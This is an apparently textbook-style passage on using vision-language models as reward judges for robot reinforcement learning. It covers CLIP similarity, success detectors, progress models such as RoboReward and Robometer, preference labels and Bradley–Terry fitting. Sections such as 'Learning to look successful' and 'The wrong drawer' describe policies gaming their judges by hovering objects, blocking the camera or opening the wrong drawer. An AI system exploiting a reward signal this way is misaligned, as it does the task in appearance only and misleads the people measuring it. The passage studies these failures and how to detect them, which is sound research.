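Reward code needs numbers, such as the angle of a cube or how far a drawer is open. A simulator supplies them exactly, but a real robot often has little more than a camera. A VLM can turn camera images into a reward without anyone writing code. It can measure how well an image matches a sentence, answer yes or no when asked whether an attempt succeeded, or grade how far the attempt got. Each of these methods judges one attempt at a time, whereas preference labels compare two.

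### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP, a VLM from 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions and moves the embeddings of mismatched images and captions apart.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this match as a reward. If s is the embedding of the current image and g the embedding of the task description, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

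R = (s · g) / (|s| × |g|).

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the task description is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The description can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The embedding of an image also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the floor. To reduce their influence, the researchers add a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the task, here "a humanoid robot", with embedding b. They scale all three embeddings to length 1 and draw a line through b and g. The direction from b to g represents the change from any humanoid to a kneeling one. The corrected reward is

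R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²,

where p is the point on the line closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0, this is the original cosine. The effect of α is easier to see if the distance is split into a part along the line and a part away from it:

R = 1 − ½ [(distance from p to g)² + (1 − α)² × (distance from s to the line)²].

With α = 0.5, anything off the line counts a quarter as much as before, and with α = 1 it doesn't count at all. Removing it entirely is risky because the line may miss something relevant to the task. Most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

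The main test used the plain cosine to train a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses. One author watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may prevent it from balancing on one leg.

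The results depended heavily on what the images looked like. With the simulator's standard graphics, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The scores from larger CLIP models matched human labels steadily better, but kneeling never succeeded with the three smaller models and always succeeded with the largest, so a gradual improvement in the reward model can cause a sudden change in what a policy learns.

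This reward is computed from one image at a time, so it suits a pose the robot should hold but not a task in which the order of events matters. The cosine also has no fixed value that indicates the task is done. *Yuheng* (2026), a study of progress rewards, adds that such measures often become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or type of robot changes.

### Asking for a yes or no

Newer VLMs can answer questions about a video. A success detector receives frames from an attempt along with the instruction, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Researchers usually query it once, at the end of the attempt, because running a large model at every step is slow.

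Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy to place a nut on a peg with a simulated robot arm, using only a VLM's yes-or-no answers about whether the task was complete as the reward. Over five training runs, the policy collected increasing reward but never completed the task. In tasks of this kind, VLMs often answered yes too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the object.

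Their remedy is to improve the question. A person first records three to ten demonstrations and marks where each one succeeds. Cutting each demonstration off at every possible point gives many short clips, most of which end before the task is complete. A second VLM then looks at clips that the detector got wrong and rewrites the instruction, and the system keeps the new wording if it scores higher on

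share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The researchers gave the second term a tiny weight because they worry much more about false positives than about missed successes. With this weighting, a wording that makes the detector always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches that found such a wording rarely went on to find a better one, so the researchers ran several searches with different starting points and VLMs. With an improved instruction, a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot without a hand-written reward.

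### When success is rare

False positives do the most damage early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the detector accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so only 45 of the 140 rewarded attempts (32%) are real successes.

In general, if p is the success rate, a the share of successes accepted and f the share of failures accepted, then

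real share of rewarded attempts = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The table compares this detector with a stricter one that accepts 60% of successes and 1% of failures.

| Policy's success rate | Real share, lenient detector | Real share, strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 38% |
| 5% | 32% | 76% |
| 20% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |

The strict detector rejects a third of the successes that the lenient one accepts, but its rewards are far more reliable when the success rate is low.

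Reinforcement learning can still work when only 32% of accepted attempts are real successes. If the detector accepts failures at random, a policy with success rate p earns an average reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p per attempt. This still rises with p, so the errors slow learning without changing the goal. But a detector with the same overall error rates could make all 95 of its false acceptances on one kind of failure, such as holding an object just above its target. If it accepts that behaviour every time, hovering earns 1 per attempt and a real success earns only 0.9 on average, so the policy does best by always hovering.

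A detector's mistakes matter more directly when a policy learns by imitating the attempts the detector accepted, because every false positive becomes an example to copy. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy this way in *VLAW*. A world model generates video of what the robot's cameras would show after each action, producing 500 imagined attempts per task. A VLM picks out the successes, and the policy trains on those together with successful real attempts.

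The researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand to check the VLM. When it gave a plain yes or no, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures. At those rates, if only 5% of attempts succeeded, about 7% of the accepted ones would be real successes. The researchers therefore switched to using the probability that the model gave to the word "yes", and counted an attempt as a success only if this was above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives.

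A strict threshold suits VLAW because imagined attempts are easy to generate, so it can discard some good ones. Over two rounds, the average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only successful real attempts. These figures measure the whole method rather than the threshold. A threshold helps only when the model assigns lower probabilities to its false positives than to real successes. If it assigns a probability of 1 to a hovering object having landed, no threshold below 1 will catch the mistake.

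### Grading progress over time

A yes-or-no score is the same for a robot that almost finished a task and one that never moved, while a progress score gives partial credit. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a VLM estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. The method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), uses a skilled demonstration as its standard, so frame t of a demonstration with T frames should get a value of t/T.

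When a VLM was shown the video in order, its scores rose steadily from the first frame to the last, whatever the robot did. The researchers suspect that models learn to rely on frame order because their training videos are always in order. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so the model has to score each one by its content. The first frame stays in place to show where the video starts, because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. According to *ROVER* (2025), a later study of video reasoning for robots, GVL's prompt also asks for a negative percentage if the scene is further from the goal than it was at the start.

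The researchers tested GVL using Value-Order Correlation, the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. On demonstrations from 50 robot datasets, most of the correlations were clearly positive, even though GVL involved no training on robots. Adding examples to the prompt improved the predictions, even when the examples were videos of people.

If a model sees frames in order, it can get a perfect score on this measure for every successful demonstration by ignoring the images and counting upwards. The measure also gives little information about failed attempts, which make up most of what a policy produces early in training.

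### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first compared three kinds of reward that a VLM can be trained to predict: success or failure, a continuous progress value, and a progress grade from 1 to 5. On three simulated robot arm tasks, policies trained on either kind of predicted progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on predicted success or failure did much worse. The true success signal is also binary, so the poor results came from errors in predicting success rather than from using a binary reward. One possible reason is that a small misjudgment of progress changes the reward by one grade, while wrongly predicting success changes it from the lowest value to the highest.

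The team chose the five grades because people can assign them more consistently than continuous values. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

Large robot datasets contain mostly successes, so a model trained on them sees few low grades. The researchers made more from the successful videos in two ways:

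- **Relabelling** keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans the alternatives, a smaller model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the result.
- **Clipping** keeps the instruction and ends the video early, before the robot has finished.

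The dataset also includes attempts from RoboArena, a collection of robot evaluations that includes natural failures graded by people. The full dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 were used to train two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades without relabelling or clipping, and to 1.075 with relabelling but no clipping.

The test set contains 2,831 human-checked examples from 14 types of robot. The table shows how far a selection of the 22 models tested were from the correct grade on average.

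| Rank | Model | All sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall ranking may overstate the accuracy of the top two models. GPT-5 mini helped to write the relabelled examples and filtered out those whose grades did not match its own, and RoboReward was trained on examples from the same process. The RoboArena column is a fairer test because people watched and graded real attempts. RoboReward 8B still leads there, but its advantage over Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it started from, shrinks from 0.227 overall to 0.079. Accuracy also varied widely between sources. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.100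 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and by 1.394 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

An average error doesn't show how harmful the mistakes are. A judge with an average error of 0.665 could be off by one on two-thirds of its grades, or it could give the top grade to a complete failure in one attempt out of six. The second kind of judge would be much more dangerous to train on.

Finally, the researchers used the judges to train a real robot arm. They started with a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, then trained it for 6,000 steps on each task, giving it a reward at the end of every attempt. Each success rate comes from 20 test attempts.

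| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically for robotics, but that alone did not make it a good judge. RoboReward beat it by eight attempts out of 20 on the monkey task, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The five-attempt gap between RoboReward and the human is less certain.

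### Newer progress models

RoboReward's ranking covers general models released up to December 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a newer specialised judge on more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot. For each frame, it predicts progress and the probability of success. Failed attempts have no obvious progress values, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two attempts is better. Liang and colleagues also played parts of successful videos backwards to teach the model that progress can be lost.

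They compared several judges on 976 new attempts from three institutions. The first column of numbers is a version of Value-Order Correlation on successful videos. The second is Kendall's tau, which here measures how well the final scores separate failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task.

| Model | Order within successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL (with GPT-5 mini) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
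| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboDopamine-8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Like VLAW's judge, TOPReward uses the probability that a VLM assigns to a positive answer. RoboDopamine normally receives a picture of the goal but had to run without one here.

The two columns measure different abilities, and a model can follow progress in a successful video almost perfectly yet be poor at recognising a failed one. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress scored 0.93 in the first column and 0.31 in the second. Adding comparisons and failures to the training doubled the second score but barely changed the first.

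Robometer's progress labels come from elapsed time. If a robot spends half of a demonstration reaching for a cup, the label is 0.5 before the cup has moved. *Yuheng* (November 2026) instead ties progress to reference images of key moments in the task. *ProcVLM* (2026) ties it to the steps of the procedure. It tests its model against Robometer and RoboDopamine on clips of about a second, which are too short to reveal how much time has passed. Two other papers from late 2026, *RoboStep* and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, also focus on following a task through its steps or through mistakes and corrections. These projects use different tests, so their scores can't be combined into one ranking.

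### Learning to look successful

A judge that sees only images has to give the same reward to any two situations that look the same. If the one that merely looks right is easier to reach, training will favour it. This can happen in several ways:

- **Hidden contact.** A gripper can block the view of its own fingertips, so a firm grasp and a near miss look alike. Force is invisible too, and people rating videos of care robots had the same difficulty.
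- **Camera angle.** From above, an object in front of a target can look as if it were on it. The robot claw that learned to place itself between the camera and an object fooled human judges in this way.
- **Hovering objects.** A toy held just above a towel looks much like one lying on it. A policy that never lets go also avoids the risk of dropping the toy in the wrong place.

VLMs can score a failed attempt above a successful one. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hovering above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe these videos, it recognised the objects correctly but invented the decisive event, such as fingers closing around the handle.

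These errors of judgment don't prove that a policy learned to exploit them. The evidence from trained policies mostly concerns a different mistake, acting on the wrong object. Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm with a 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model, and the model often gave top marks when the arm picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early, and training reinforced the error. Success rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, training with RoboReward brought no improvement, while Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%.

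### The wrong drawer

Robometer has a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, but the judges had no access to this record. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

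| Source of reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 attempts, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record, each also over 120 attempts.

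Someone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well. Testing the judge beforehand would not have helped much either, because most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. The judge scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts.

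The policy didn't need to prefer the wrong drawer for the problem to grow. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

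A larger β means a stronger penalty. Under mild training, any type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Suppose β was 0.5 and every attempt earned exactly the average reward for its type, which is about 0.18 for failures other than wrong-drawer openings. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 23%, while the other failures, which achieved little, would become less common. After the actual training, successes made up about 27% of attempts and wrong-drawer openings about 25%.

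Stronger training favors the types of attempt with the very highest scores. In some of the paper's experiments, attempts involving the wrong drawer had the top scores, and the success rate eventually fell.

Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, so that it would learn to give no reward for doing a different task well. But when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It recognised the task as opening a drawer without distinguishing which drawer. The researchers recommend training judges on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

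### Testing a judge before training

The formula also suggests a test that needs no training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt and compares the judge's average score for each label. If wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace, they will probably become more common with training. The test takes between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video, while a single training run used 5,040.

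The test was correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. One task was to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. The test predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, where Robometer's reward raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell to zero. The test can compare only failure types that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

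Changing the video that Robometer scores largely solves the problem. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, renders the video again and sends that version to Robometer. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then seems to have achieved nothing, and its average score falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Policies trained on this reward improved as much as those trained on the simulator's own record, with almost no increase in wrong-drawer attempts. Two other fixes were less effective. With gentler training, wrong-drawer attempts still increase, only more slowly. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moves doesn't work because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

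This repair requires a simulator, at least during training, and it only addresses cases where the robot handles the wrong object. If the robot crushes the right object or holds it just above the target, the new video is as misleading as the old one. For such cases, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends supplementing the judge's images with measurements, such as speed when the task is about speed.

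## Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

When a VLM grades attempts one at a time, it has to apply scores such as 3 or 5 consistently. Comparing attempts avoids this requirement because the VLM doesn't assign scores. It takes two images or videos and returns a preference label, which indicates either the one that fits the task better or no preference.

### What a comparison keeps and loses

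Suppose a VLM's grade is the attempt's real quality, plus an error shared by all attempts in the scene, plus an error specific to that attempt. Subtracting one attempt's grade from another's removes the shared error. If odd lighting adds a point to every grade, attempts that deserve 3 and 2 get 4 and 3, which are still in the right order. Subtraction doesn't remove an error that affects only one of the two attempts, such as one caused by the gripper hiding the object in one image but not the other.

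A label also carries less information than a good grade. It doesn't show whether one drawer is one centimetre further open than the other or twenty, or whether the better attempt succeeded. Early in training, most pairs contain two failures (at a success rate of 5%, about 90% of randomly chosen pairs, since 0.95² ≈ 0.90). Such a pair is still useful if one attempt got further, but if both achieved nothing, the VLM can only report no preference or guess.

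### The Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs a number at each step, so the labels have to become a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose a reward model scores an image of an open drawer at 3.2 and one of a half-open drawer at 1.2. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the open drawer is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and no gap gives 50%.

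Training adjusts a neural network that computes r from an image so that the labels become as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the actual label. If the two images' values of r differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the label favors the image with the higher r and 2.13 when it favors the other.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. The labels therefore can't rule out a constant bonus at every step. If attempts end on success, such a bonus can reward the agent for not finishing, as the contact bonus for pushing an object can.

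The size of the gap between two learned rewards is also hard to interpret. If the VLM always picks the more open drawer, fitting widens the gap whether the drawers differ by one centimetre or twenty. Some noise in the VLM's choices helps, because mixed labels on close pairs keep their gaps small.

### RL-VLM-F step by step

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built a complete training method on such labels. A person supplies one sentence describing the goal, and the method repeats these steps:

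1. The policy acts, and the system stores an image of each step.
2. At intervals, the system draws random pairs of stored images.
3. The VLM describes both images and compares how well each achieves the goal. A further prompt contains this analysis and asks for a label: first image, second image or no discernible difference.
4. The system discards the pairs without a preference and fits the reward model to the rest.
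5. It recalculates the reward of all past experience with the new model, since the old rewards are out of date.
6. The policy continues training on the recalculated rewards.

Asking for the analysis before the label helped. With a single prompt, policies did worse on three of the four tasks tested.

The seven test tasks were balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. Visual judgment suits the cloth and rope tasks because reward code would have to track many points on the material.

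On all seven tasks, RL-VLM-F beat every other image-based reward, including CLIP similarity and a version in which the same VLM scored single images from 0 to 1. On every task except cloth folding, it also matched or beat a reward model fitted to perfect labels, which the researchers derived from the benchmark's own reward. It beat that model on the sweeping task, possibly because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

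The researchers made the robot arm invisible in the images for the drawer, ball and cube tasks, which kept the gripper from blocking the view. This is easy in a simulator, but images from a real camera would need to be edited to remove the arm.

On the drawer task, the reward model trained on the VLM's direct scores predicted zero throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the scores during training were zero, so always predicting zero kept the error low. The direct scores therefore failed partly for a reason unrelated to how well the VLM interprets images, and a method that corrects the imbalance might make them more competitive.

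### The case for ratings

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) present ERL-VLM in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. The method has a VLM rate single images or short sequences on a scale such as "bad", "average" and "good" instead of comparing pairs. They argue that a preference label carries little information, that a pair roughly doubles the material the VLM must process, and that VLMs often report differences that don't exist between similar attempts. Allowing "no preference" prevents some of these errors but wastes the query.

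ERL-VLM fits a reward model to the ratings. It adds up the predicted rewards over a sequence, rescales the total to R, between 0 and 1, and divides that range into one band per rating. The probability of rating i is proportional to

exp(−(R − lower edge of band i) × (R − upper edge of band i)).

The product is negative only when R lies inside the band, so that rating gets the highest probability.

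Two changes made the fitting stable. Every training batch includes all the ratings, with extra weight on rare ones, so "bad" doesn't dominate early in training. The method also replaces the usual logarithmic loss with the mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. Changing the loss helped more.

With the same VLM and the same number of queries, ERL-VLM beat RL-VLM-F and the other baselines in six of seven comparisons and roughly tied with RL-VLM-F on opening a drawer. Three comparisons were robot-arm tasks, and the other four were groups of household tasks, such as cooling an object in a fridge. Each method had 1,500 queries for the 20 household tasks, or 75 per task. RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing on the household tasks.

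This is good evidence for ratings when queries are scarce, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback, because the two methods also used different losses; RL-VLM-F kept the logarithmic one. RL-VLM-F's failures on the arm tasks may also depend on the setup. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, ran it with a newer Gemini model and reported 100% success on the ball and sweeping tasks, where Luu and colleagues found it struggled. However, Chen and colleagues counted the best checkpoint of each run, a more generous measure.

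### Adding comparisons to progress scores

Robometer is a reward model that learns from both kinds of label. Liang and colleagues cut both videos in each comparison to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. They then trained versions with parts of the method removed. The table shows Kendall's tau between each version's final scores and the true order of attempts.

| Training signal | Unseen simulated tasks | New attempts from three institutions |
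|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The middle row used successful videos, played partly backwards or paired with the wrong instruction, in place of recorded failures. The last row adds failed attempts, which means more data, so the further gain isn't due to the comparisons alone. On two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with the full version's reward than with the reduced versions' rewards.

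*Event2Reward* (October 2026) found no such benefit on four tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. The average was 19.6 for progress alone and 19.4 for progress with preferences. One task improved from 6.6 to 16.1 and another fell from 37.0 to 24.4. With averages that vary by 10 to 14 points, these results can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they suggest that better ranking of recorded attempts doesn't always produce better policies.

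### Noisy and order-dependent labels

VLMs make more mistakes on pairs that are close in progress. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the true difference in progress and found that correct labels generally became more common as the difference grew, while wrong labels and "no preference" became rarer.

Accuracy also varies between models. Chen and colleagues gave ten models 100 image pairs for each task, with the correct answers split evenly between the two labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 70% to 91% of pairs, depending on the task. Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

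Swapping the two images exposes a bias towards one position. Chen and colleagues apply this test to a small network trained on the VLM's labels. During policy training, the network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. The agent gets +1 if the network gives the newer image a probability above 0.52 in one order and the older image a probability below 0.48 in the other. It gets −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. A network that gave 0.7 to whichever image came first would therefore produce no reward. Performance dropped noticeably without this check. Querying the VLM at every step also worked less well than using the trained network, which smooths out some of the VLM's noise and takes much less compute to run.

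Muslimani and colleagues change the loss instead. Under the logarithmic loss, a wrong label becomes more expensive the more confidently the model contradicts it: about 5 for a gap of 5, and 10 for a gap of 10. A few bad labels can therefore pull the reward a long way. Their Soft-TAC loss is

1 − y × tanh(α × (return of A − return of B)),

averaged over the pairs, where y is 1 if the label favours A and −1 if it favours B, and α sets the sensitivity. No single pair can cost more than 2. They prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong labels leave the best reward unchanged, provided that every pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. The error rate may differ from pair to pair. In tests on three standard control tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat the logarithmic loss.

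### Circular preferences

Labels can also form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. No set of scores fits this, because the three score differences would all have to be positive but add up to zero. If the labels are equally consistent, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score, and the agent learns nothing from these labels.

Circular comparisons may come from mistakes, but some tasks are circular by nature. In Chen and colleagues' RingWorld, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop, so every position is better than the one before it, all the way round. A reward model that scores single images failed on this task, while the network that compares the current image with an earlier one succeeded.

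The full method averages both kinds of reward. On four Minecraft tasks, such as milking a cow and fighting a spider, it succeeded in 52% to 95% of attempts, compared with 29% to 53% for RL-VLM-F. Each figure comes from only three training runs with five test attempts per run, and the results for RL-VLM-F varied widely.

If an agent is rewarded based on comparisons between moments and the network has mistakenly learned a circular preference, the agent can keep collecting +1 by repeating the cycle. Differences between fixed scores would cancel over each cycle, as potential-based rewards do, but Chen and colleagues found that rewards computed from such differences worked less well because the underlying scores were unreliable.

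### Choosing among written rewards in Gran Turismo

Comparisons of finished policies can also replace the fitness score in the outer loop. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this for a racing game. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a single number.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, a filter keeps five, and the system trains a driver on each. GPT-4.1 then compares all ten pairs of drivers, using matching 15-second clips of their laps and a record of the cars' data, and describes the differences. A language model reads the descriptions and must pick a winner from each pair. A Bradley–Terry ranking combines the ten labels. Because each pair is compared once, the driver with the most wins ranks first, so one wrong label often doesn't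 change the result. A person comments on the top driver, and the comments go into the next round's prompt.

The researchers compared the final drivers with GT Sophy, which can beat top human players and was trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long time. They disqualified any driver that spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy training runs. They ran each version of the system ten times.

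| Version | Human comments | Selection by comparison | Not disqualified | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round | Yes | No | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model's comments only | No | Yes | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have mattered more than selection. The difference between ten and eight clean drivers could easily be chance, but the drop to three is much harder to explain by chance. A ranking always produces a winner, even if all five drivers keep hitting other cars, but a person can say that none is acceptable.

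The labels were fairly good. Ten people who knew the game judged pairs from the same system. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time. Given only the cars' data, the model agreed with them 71% of the time. Given only video, it agreed 63% of the time, although the people had judged from video.

The filter probably contributed little. It uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check new rewards against the labels collected so far. In a separate test, it needed about 100 labels to predict the later winners reliably, but the system had only 30 by the start of the last round.

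*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes this method in its program but not in its comparison of benchmark scores. On robot-arm tasks, it measured the method's rewards at a distance of about 0.3 from the human reference, compared with 0.2 for Eureka, RDA and CARD. Since distance hardly predicted performance, this result doesn't show whether ranking by pairs works better or worse than RDA's ranking by grades.

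### Outside the compared pairs

A reward model fitted to comparisons learns the differences in reward between the images it was trained on. Its scores for other images are extrapolations, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. If an unusual arm position happens to score higher than a finished task, training can push the policy toward that position instead of toward finishing the task.

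RL-VLM-F counters this by labelling new images as the policy changes, but random sampling can be slow to pick up a new trick. If 1% of the stored images show the trick, about 2% of random pairs include it, or one pair in a batch of 50. That pair also has to be labelled correctly and outweigh the older pairs. Choosing pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain would help only if its predictions about the trick are uncertain.

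Refitting the reward model can change the rewards it assigns to the same behavior. Chen and colleagues scored one expert demonstration with the same reward model after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps and got substantially different rewards. The policy is therefore trained on a reward that keeps changing, even though recalculating past rewards keeps its experience consistent with the latest version.

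Wang and colleagues also checked their learned rewards along expert demonstrations. The rewards broadly followed true progress but were noisy, with many local dips, and on the sweeping task the highest reward didn't come at the point of greatest progress. Expert demonstrations are also the easiest test for a learned reward, because they don't include the odd states that a policy might discover while maximizing it.

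More labels can't correct an error that the judge makes every time, as when people comparing clips of the robot claw misjudged them. Soft-TAC's guarantee doesn't cover such a case, because labels for that kind of pair are wrong more often than right.

Training on a fixed set of recordings limits the policy's ability to find such errors. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) labels pairs from an existing dataset, fits the reward once and trains the policy on the same data. This prevents the policy from exploring new high-scoring states during training, but also from practising behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

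### When each kind of feedback fits

Ratings suit tasks where each rating level has a clear visual meaning, especially when each query is expensive. Luu and colleagues found that two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the answer is yes or no, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four levels did worse on both tasks, probably because the VLM applied them inconsistently.

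Comparisons are more useful than scores when quality has no natural endpoint, as with a folded cloth or a style of driving, and when choosing among a few finished policies. They work best when the pairs differ visibly and the designer can collect many labels. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests ranked lists instead of pairs. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise preferences. Adding an attempt that the designer already considers acceptable would restore some of the absolute standard that comparisons lack, since a candidate that ranks below it isn't good enough.

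Progress scores fit long tasks, where the robot needs feedback before the end. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a final success signal can't distinguish a robot that is advancing from one that is standing still or undoing its work. RoboReward's policies also learned better from predicted progress than from predicted success. But a system that has to stop an attempt or move to the next stage needs a yes-or-no judgment, so Robometer predicts success separately.

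## Language-model judgments as intrinsic reward in games

A VLM that compares folded cloths or racing laps judges progress on a stated task. A language model can also judge whether a game event is promising in general, before anyone knows whether it will help. These judgments can serve as an intrinsic reward, which encourages exploration or sensible behaviour and is usually added to the task's own reward.

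Open-ended games such as NetHack, Crafter and Minecraft suit this approach because their tasks are long and their rewards rare. Winning NetHack takes tens to hundreds of thousands of steps (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*), and the dungeon is different every time. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which many achievements depend on earlier ones. Events in these games are also easy to put into words. NetHack shows a short message, such as "You find a hidden door", on 10% to 20% of its screens. A language model can judge such a message directly, whereas reward code for Minecraft has to compute progress from the game's variables.

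### Novel and sensible behaviour

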